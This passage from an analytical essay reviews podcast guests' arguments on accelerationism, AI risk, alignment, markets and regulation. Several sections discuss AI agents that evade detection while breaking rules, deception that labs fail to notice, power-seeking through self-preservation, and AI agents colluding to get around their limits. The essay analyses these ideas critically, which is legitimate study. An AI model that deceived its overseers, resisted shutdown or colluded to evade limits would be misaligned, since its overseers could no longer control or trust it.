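The first step draws on Jeremy England, a physicist with a thermodynamic theory of life. One listener, whose comment appears on Upcarta's *Guillaume Verdon* (2023), had waited almost ten years to hear someone mention England in an interview, and was thrilled when Verdon's conversation with Lex Fridman did. England's work starts from a well-established result. For a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature *T*, take any sequence of molecular steps that releases an amount of heat *Q*. Then

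probability of the sequence ÷ probability of its exact reverse = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Processes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo.

That isn't enough to support Verdon's claim. The formula compares a process with its own reversal, not with the other things that could have happened. It explains why a burned match won't unburn, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will strike one. A forest fire also gives off heat much faster than a living forest does. Verdon can reply that a lasting civilisation would release more heat than a fire in the long run. It probably would, but heat released in the future doesn't affect what molecules do now. Evolution and markets do favour growth in many circumstances, though there are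 also many exceptions. The evidence for this comes from biology and economics, and the physics adds little to it.

### From "nature favours growth" to "growth is good"

Even if the physics did show that growth wins, it wouldn't follow that growth is good. Natural selection also favours viruses that spread well, and nobody thinks this obliges us to help them. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how, and e/acc's fourth step does the same. And if the universe makes acceleration inevitable, a movement to promote it is presumably unnecessary.

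A better version of the argument is about survival. Groups that refuse to grow lose to groups that grow, so anyone who wants their values to last should attach them to growth. Hume's objection doesn't apply to this version, because it is advice for people who already have values. But it is also a fair description of Moloch, since people have to give up any value that slows them down. In his essay, Alexander discusses the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land's version of this advice and rejects it because nature does nothing to protect the things people love.

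Verdon's movement favours measuring growth on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation using *P* watts scores (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 0.73. On this scale, a watt in an intensive care ward counts the same as a watt in a casino sign. Schmachtenberger complains that the market reduces everything to money, but energy use is an even narrower measure, because money at least reflects what somebody was willing to pay for.

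The ordinary case for growth is much stronger than the thermodynamic one. The share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from over a third in 1990 to around a tenth, mostly because of growth. That is an excellent reason to want more growth that lifts people out of poverty. AI-driven growth might stop doing so if it no longer required human workers, and then this argument would not support it.

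### Who would hold the controls?

Verdon's best argument is about power, and it doesn't depend on physics either. Nobody knows in advance which approach to AI will turn out well. If many people try different approaches, the bad ones fail and others copy the good ones. A central authority that picks one approach removes the alternatives that could show it was wrong. It would also have AI while the public did not, and fear of AI gives it an excuse to keep things that way. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* has a chapter on "doomers" and the centralisation of power. Reason asks in its title whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", modelled on the American right to bear arms. The idea is that citizens with their own AI could resist a government or a large company.

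Boeree shares Verdon's fear of centralized power, so they disagree mainly about the alternative. She told the Hear This Idea podcast that tribes used to keep selfish people in check by shunning them, which worked well enough before powerful technology, but that with enough of that technology one psychopath could ruin things for everyone. If a million people each owned an AI that could help start a pandemic, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so that year is 63%. Verdon could reply that the other owners would have AI to defend themselves with. That may be enough against software attacks, since a fix can easily be copied to every computer. It is less reassuring against a virus, because the attacker only has to infect a few people, while the defenders have to protect everybody.

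Trial and error has the same limit. It works when someone survives a failure to learn from it, and when the people a product hurts are the ones who choose it. Customers will drop an AI that gives them bad advice, but they have much less reason to drop one that serves them well while harming strangers, just as the fish farmers had little reason to filter their waste for their neighbours' sake.

Leaving the market alone doesn't keep it decentralised either. Training the best models costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and a right to own AI isn't worth much to someone who can't afford to run it. Verdon's company, Extropic, is trying to make AI cheaper to run. In October 2025, it presented a chip design and estimated from simulations that the chip could generate small images with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics processor needs. If this carried over to large models,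 far more people could run their own. It would also make Verdon rich, so he has a financial interest in arguing that AI should speed up.

### What would change their minds

Schmachtenberger and Verdon both see the market as a kind of intelligence that nobody runs, and both think AI will make it stronger. Schmachtenberger thinks it selects whatever wins soonest and pushes the harm onto others, while Verdon thinks it selects whatever captures energy and adapts, and the same company can do both.

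They differ more over whether the damage repairs itself, and the evidence on that is mixed. The European Union's greenhouse gas emissions fell by more than a third between 1990 and 2023 while its economy grew by about two-thirds, although some of the improvement came from importing goods made elsewhere. This drop counts against Schmachtenberger's view that the system can only consume more. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025, decades after the problem became widely known, which is evidence against Verdon's belief that the system corrects itself. Where pollution has fallen steeply, governments have usually played a large part.

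Neither man would put a single authority in charge of restraining competition. Schmachtenberger wants international cooperation with checks on whoever runs it, but hasn't shown how to build it. Verdon wants power spread so widely that no one needs to be trusted, but his approach would still need someone to stop the winners from buying up the losers. Verdon debated these issues with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Chartable lists the debate as a "showdown", with chapters on regulation and existential risk.

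Aviation is a useful test of both views. Airlines compete fiercely under strict safety rules, and flying has become very safe, so competition doesn't have to erode safety and regulation doesn't have to kill an industry. Verdon could reply that two companies, Boeing and Airbus, now make most of the world's large airliners, and that the cost of getting a new aircraft approved helps to keep others out. His case would be seriously weakened if AI rules reduced accidents without creating a similar duopoly. Schmachtenberger's would be seriously weakened if AI made polluting industries more efficient for years and the total damage kept falling without new rules. Unfortunately, Schmachtenberger could still say that the risk has moved somewhere else, and Verdon could say that he will be proved right in the long run.

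## Guests on AI safety, forecasting and regulation

### Breeding selfish machines

Schmachtenberger and Verdon disagree about how competition affects a civilisation, while Dan Hendrycks worries about its effect on the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and was behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Altman and Hassabis signed. In *Are AI worries overblown?*, episode 17 of Win-Win, Boeree (2024) asked him about arms races, rogue AI and the centralisation of power.

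His main argument comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Natural selection doesn't need genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it happens wherever three conditions hold, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets them all:

1. Individuals differ. Many developers build AI systems, and customers adapt them to different jobs.
2. Later generations inherit traits. Developers base new models on their most successful old ones, and rivals imitate them.
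3. Some variants spread faster than others. Companies adopt whichever systems help them to compete.

Hendrycks adds that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. An AI is selfish in his sense if it gains influence at people's expense, whether or not it intends harm. He compares an agent that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected.

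If 1% of agents followed the looser rule and their numbers grew 5% faster per generation than those of the law-abiding agents, they would be in the majority after 95 generations. That would take people a couple of thousand years, but Hendrycks expects AI systems could eventually go through many generations in minutes.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes the same pressure on military leaders. A leader might think that automating weapons carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, with extinction as a possible result, but that refusing to automate means a 99% chance of losing a war. Many would automate. If both sides do so and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither has gained an advantage.

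The most thorough reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs and cows do too, and breeders selected those animals for docility. AI developers have even more control than breeders, since they can redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a rival, whereas evolution in the wild mostly makes small changes within separate family lines. If customers and regulators want obedient AI, even a ruthless market will produce it.

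Both sides are describing the same calculation with different numbers. If customers catch and scrap 10% of the rule-breaking agents in each generation, the 5% advantage becomes a 5.5% disadvantage, and the looser rule dies out. The break-even catch rate is a little under 5%. So the disagreement is mostly about whether people can spot the bad behaviour, which is hard when an agent is good at not getting caught.

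In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry has since answered a similar objection from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which didn't make the animals harder to control, while AI companies are breeding for intelligence, which might make AI harder to control. Boudry replies that chess computers have become vastly better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak example, because a chess program can only choose moves. His better point is that labs retrain models that deceive people, so training doesn't favour deception. But he also accepts that a partly successful campaign against AI systems reproducing in the wild would favour the ones that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A lab that removes only the deception it notices could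 likewise favour models whose deception it misses.

Hendrycks weakens his case by defining selfishness too broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and puts people out of work, a definition that would also cover the power loom. Even plenty of evidence for that kind of selfishness would be weak evidence about whether AI systems will deceive their owners. His argument is a good reason to expect pressure towards dangerous traits wherever they are profitable and hard to detect, but it doesn't show that this pressure will overcome the efforts of the people who choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if those people lost control of the choice.

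Another argument for expecting AI to seek power, called instrumental convergence, doesn't involve evolution. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you stay switched on and have plenty of resources. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside, though Boudry considers its assumptions about intelligence and motivation contested in his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). If the argument is right, careful breeding would be less reassuring.

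### Alignment without a master

Emmett Shear, Boeree's guest in episode 47 (September 2025), thinks obedience is the wrong goal for AI development. He co-founded the streaming site Twitch, was interim chief executive of OpenAI for a few days during the upheaval of November 2023, and now runs an AI company called Softmax.

Most labs try to make AI follow an instruction, a set of rules or a person's intentions. Shear calls this hierarchical alignment because the AI obeys whoever controls it. Softmax's *Scaling alignment* describes this approach as a trap that works best when the AI is weak, because as the AI gets smarter, the person giving it orders will more often be the one who is wrong.

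Shear's alternative is organic alignment, in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of helping the group flourish, while each keeps its own role. The standard example is a body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but keep the same animal alive. Families, teams and ant colonies are looser examples. Shear wants AI to care about people as members of a common group. According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, he also wants it to be able to refuse harmful requests.

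Softmax studies this with small AI agents in simple, game-like worlds. The agents learn by reinforcement, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. Each agent has to find a useful role while the others are still looking for theirs, so the right behaviour keeps changing. Softmax plans to get small groups to cooperate, treat each successful group as a larger agent, put several of those together, and repeat until the resulting agents are capable enough to align with people.

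*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay from the company, shows what it thinks ordinary training leaves out. It discusses an internet poll in which everyone must press one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red is always safe for the person pressing it, and if everyone does so, nobody dies. But if 49% press blue, 49% die. AI models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal warns that the results changed with the wording, so they don't prove much. But he is right that an agent can't find the best answer by analysing the game alone, because it also has to know what sort of population it is in. The careful lab in the assurance game likewise needs to know what the other labs are like.

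During the episode's group questions, someone objected that agents aligned with each other needn't be aligned with humans. This is the best objection to Shear's programme, and his favourite example, the cells in a body, makes it stronger. Those cells cooperate largely because they have nearly identical genes, and a liver cell can pass on its genes only through the body's eggs or sperm. When a cell line starts reproducing for itself, it becomes cancer. A thousand copies of one AI model are in a similar position, since they share a design and will probably succeed or fail together, but people are not. Organic alignment may therefore be easiest among AI systems and hardest between AI systems and us, and a well-coordinated group of AI systems with other aims would be more dangerous than a poorly coordinated one. Commenters on *Humans are alignment generators*, a LessWrong post about the interview,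 mention a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents helped each other get around their limits.

Shear distinguishes the capacity to align from alignment with humanity, and hopes that agents with this capacity will also align with people. They might, but Softmax's own definition requires the members of a group to depend on each other, and it isn't clear what a very capable AI would need from humans. Another commenter on the post points out that Softmax's experiments use teams of equally capable agents, so they don't test what happens when one side is much stronger. Agarwal admits that the record of cooperation in nature and society includes cancers, slavery and factory farms. Farm animals are probably the most worrying precedent, because humans cooperate very well with one another to raise them.

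A comment on *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* suggests a more modest case for the idea, that it may replace a few very large failures with many small ones. That would be an improvement if people could correct the small failures, but correcting them requires some of the control that Shear wants to give up.

### Language models at the poker table

John Schultz, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, also studies AI through games. In episode 53, he explained Game Arena, a project in which general-purpose language models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players lie about who they are. Boeree disclosed that Kaggle and Google DeepMind paid for the episode, so the sponsor was also the subject. In the poker test, models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude played 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. They played so many because poker involves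 a lot of luck. If ten models all played each other, each pair would get 20,000 hands. If the result of one hand typically varied by ten big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), luck alone would still typically move a pair's result by about seven big blinds per hundred hands, which is more than many professionals hope to win. With 1,000 hands, the figure would be about 32. Schultz and Boeree also discussed whether games could teach models to cooperate and whether social games could teach them something dangerous. Two-player poker can't teach much about cooperation because it is zero-sum. Werewolf rewards both teamwork and successful lying, so it is useful for studying deception, but training models on it is questionable.

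### Would the markets have noticed?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the most sceptical of these guests. In episode 51 (January 2026), he told Boeree and Kurganov that intelligence alone doesn't decide what happens in a society. Companies, governments and people are slow to adopt new technology, and he sees their inflexibility as a bigger problem than superintelligence going rogue.

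This argument is persuasive about AI's benefits, since an AI might design a good drug in an afternoon, but the trials would still take years. It is less reassuring about harm, because someone using AI to attack a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to adopt anything. Hendrycks would add that slow institutions don't always stay slow. If companies that let AI make decisions outperform those that rely on committees, the committees will tend to disappear.

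Cowen also regards market prices as an underrated source of evidence about AI risk. Traders have money at stake, and anyone who knew disaster was coming could profit by betting on it. If prices look normal, perhaps the danger is small, or at least the people who predict it don't believe in it enough to invest accordingly.

The stock market is a poor measure of extinction risk. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives, and traders think there is a 10% chance that it won't. If the price fell to $90 to reflect that risk, buyers would push it back towards $100, because they would make $10 a share if humanity survived and would have no use for the money if it didn't.

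Interest rates are a better test. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should raise the interest rate that borrowers have to pay. In a standard simplified model,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (*θ* × expected growth)

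where "real" means after inflation, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people came to expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year, it would jump to 11%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found long-term rates far too low for savers to be expecting anything like that.

Their method is much worse at detecting danger. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, which would raise the interest rate from 3% to about 4%. Many people would find that risk intolerable, but government borrowing or a change at the central bank could just as easily raise the rate by one percentage point. Cowen could reply that most stories about AI catastrophe begin with an economic boom, which traders ought to see coming. That's a fair point against anyone who expects years of explosive growth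 first, but it's weaker if the boom is short.

The argument also assumes that traders are good at recognising an unfamiliar danger. On 19 February 2020, nearly four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, the S&P 500 closed at a record high. It then fell by about a third in less than five weeks. Covid was an easier case than AI, because there had been pandemics before and traders who bet on a crash could expect to survive and collect their profits. Calm markets are decent evidence that investors don't expect an AI boom or a moderate disaster soon, but very weak evidence about whether there is a one-in-ten chance of the worst outcome.

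Kristian Rönn, another guest and the founder of the carbon-accounting company Normative, proposes reputational markets as a remedy for Moloch traps in his 2024 book *The Darwinian Trap*. To account for the good and harm that ordinary prices leave out, people would bet on how much of either a company will turn out to have done. A company with a bad forecast would lose customers, investors and suppliers. On the fish farmers' lake, this would work if a bad reputation cost a polluter more than $299 a month. Unlike a fine, the penalty could arrive before the damage. But someone has to judge the harm to settle the bets, and companies would have strong reasons to pressure the judge. Rönn's market also shares a problem with Cowen's, which is that nobody can collect on a correct prediction of extinction.

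### The Anti-Debate

In episode 55, released on 1 April 2026, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo debated whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development runs out of control.

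Stephanie Lepp, who runs the production studio Synthesis Media, devised the format. The name is a little older, since Limberg and Barnes (2019), in *What Our Politics Needs Now*, had already called for "anti-debates" to replace televised political spectacle. After about seven minutes of introductions, the conversation went through seven stages:

| Stage | Approximate length | What the guests do |
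|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 13 minutes | Make their own case |
| Rebuttals | 6 minutes | Answer the other's case |
| Free debate | 11 minutes | Argue without set turns |
| Steelmanning | 9 minutes | Put the other's case as strongly as they can |
| Red-teaming | 6 minutes | Attack their own case |
| Synthesis | 26 minutes | Look for common ground or a new solution |
| Closing statements | 8 minutes | Sum up |

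In *Anti-Debate*, a post asking the EA Forum for feedback, Boeree (2026) called the format "still experimental". Its best feature is that the guests have to disagree properly for half an hour, and show that they understand each other, before anyone asks them to be constructive. The risk is that guests who spend 26 minutes looking for a synthesis will produce one even when one side is right.

Ball and Kokotajlo were a promising pair for it because they already agreed on a lot. Both appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* in 2024, the year Kokotajlo left OpenAI after losing hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. In a joint article for *Time* that October, they proposed that leading labs disclose the capabilities of models still in development, the goals they train models to follow, and their reasons for thinking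 the models safe. They also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

They also largely agree on how powerful AI will become. Ball told Wiblin that he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he doubts that it will be all-powerful from the start, and he thinks most proposals for regulating it are premature and could lock in bad rules. He prefers several layers of technical defence, along with private governance, in which independent bodies set safety standards and check that labs meet them.

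Private governance is vulnerable because the checkers compete too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many bad securities. Ball would have the government license the checkers, which should help, but officials would then need to know enough about AI to notice a lax one, which is much of the difficulty of regulating labs directly.

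Kokotajlo is more afraid of what happens if nobody intervenes. He told Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their best few AIs, so that about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Nobody would have chosen those minds' values, because nobody yet knows how to instil values reliably. His later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out what he wants governments to do about this. He told Lawfare that it assumes the government follows his advice.

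The episode opened with the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over the company's limits on using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A government that regulates AI also buys it, and may want fewer safeguards than the company does. Kokotajlo's fear of a few people controlling AI applies to officials as much as to executives.

Ball and Kokotajlo still disagree, mainly about timing. Ball wants more evidence before making rules that are hard to undo, which is sensible if there is time to act on that evidence. But if a law takes two years to pass and the first clear warning comes 18 months before the disaster, waiting for the warning means acting too late. Transparency appeals to both men because it gives Ball better evidence and Kokotajlo an earlier warning. But transparency doesn't settle what a government should do when a lab reports that its new model is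 dangerous.

In episode 52, Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, discussed what comes afterwards. He runs Forethought, which studies how to manage the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, and he worries that an authoritarian government could use that transition to make its power permanent. He distrusts blueprints for utopia because earlier generations' ideals often look terrible to later ones. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state of the world from which humanity could still reach a very good future after working out what that is. This is a sensible aim, but competition could undermine it, as in the problem Alexander described but on a much larger scale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that, even if people solve alignment, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" values focused only on growth. A world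 that kept its options open could then lose them to whoever expanded fastest.

### Who gets a hearing

These eight guests include people who disagree with Boeree. Cowen rejects much of her view of AI risk, Ball opposes most of the regulation that would slow an AI race, and Shear thinks the usual aim of alignment research is a mistake. Ball and Cowen trust markets more than she does, though neither is an effective accelerationist.

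The guests differ widely on remedies but less on whose problems they consider. Most come from technology, economics or philosophy, and most discuss AI as a force that will reshape civilisation. None is there mainly to speak for people whose jobs, artwork or neighbourhoods AI companies are already affecting, although Hendrycks and Boeree did discuss deepfakes. No guest speaks for China's labs or government either, which is a pity on a programme about races, because many arguments for racing depend on guesses about what the other side would do.
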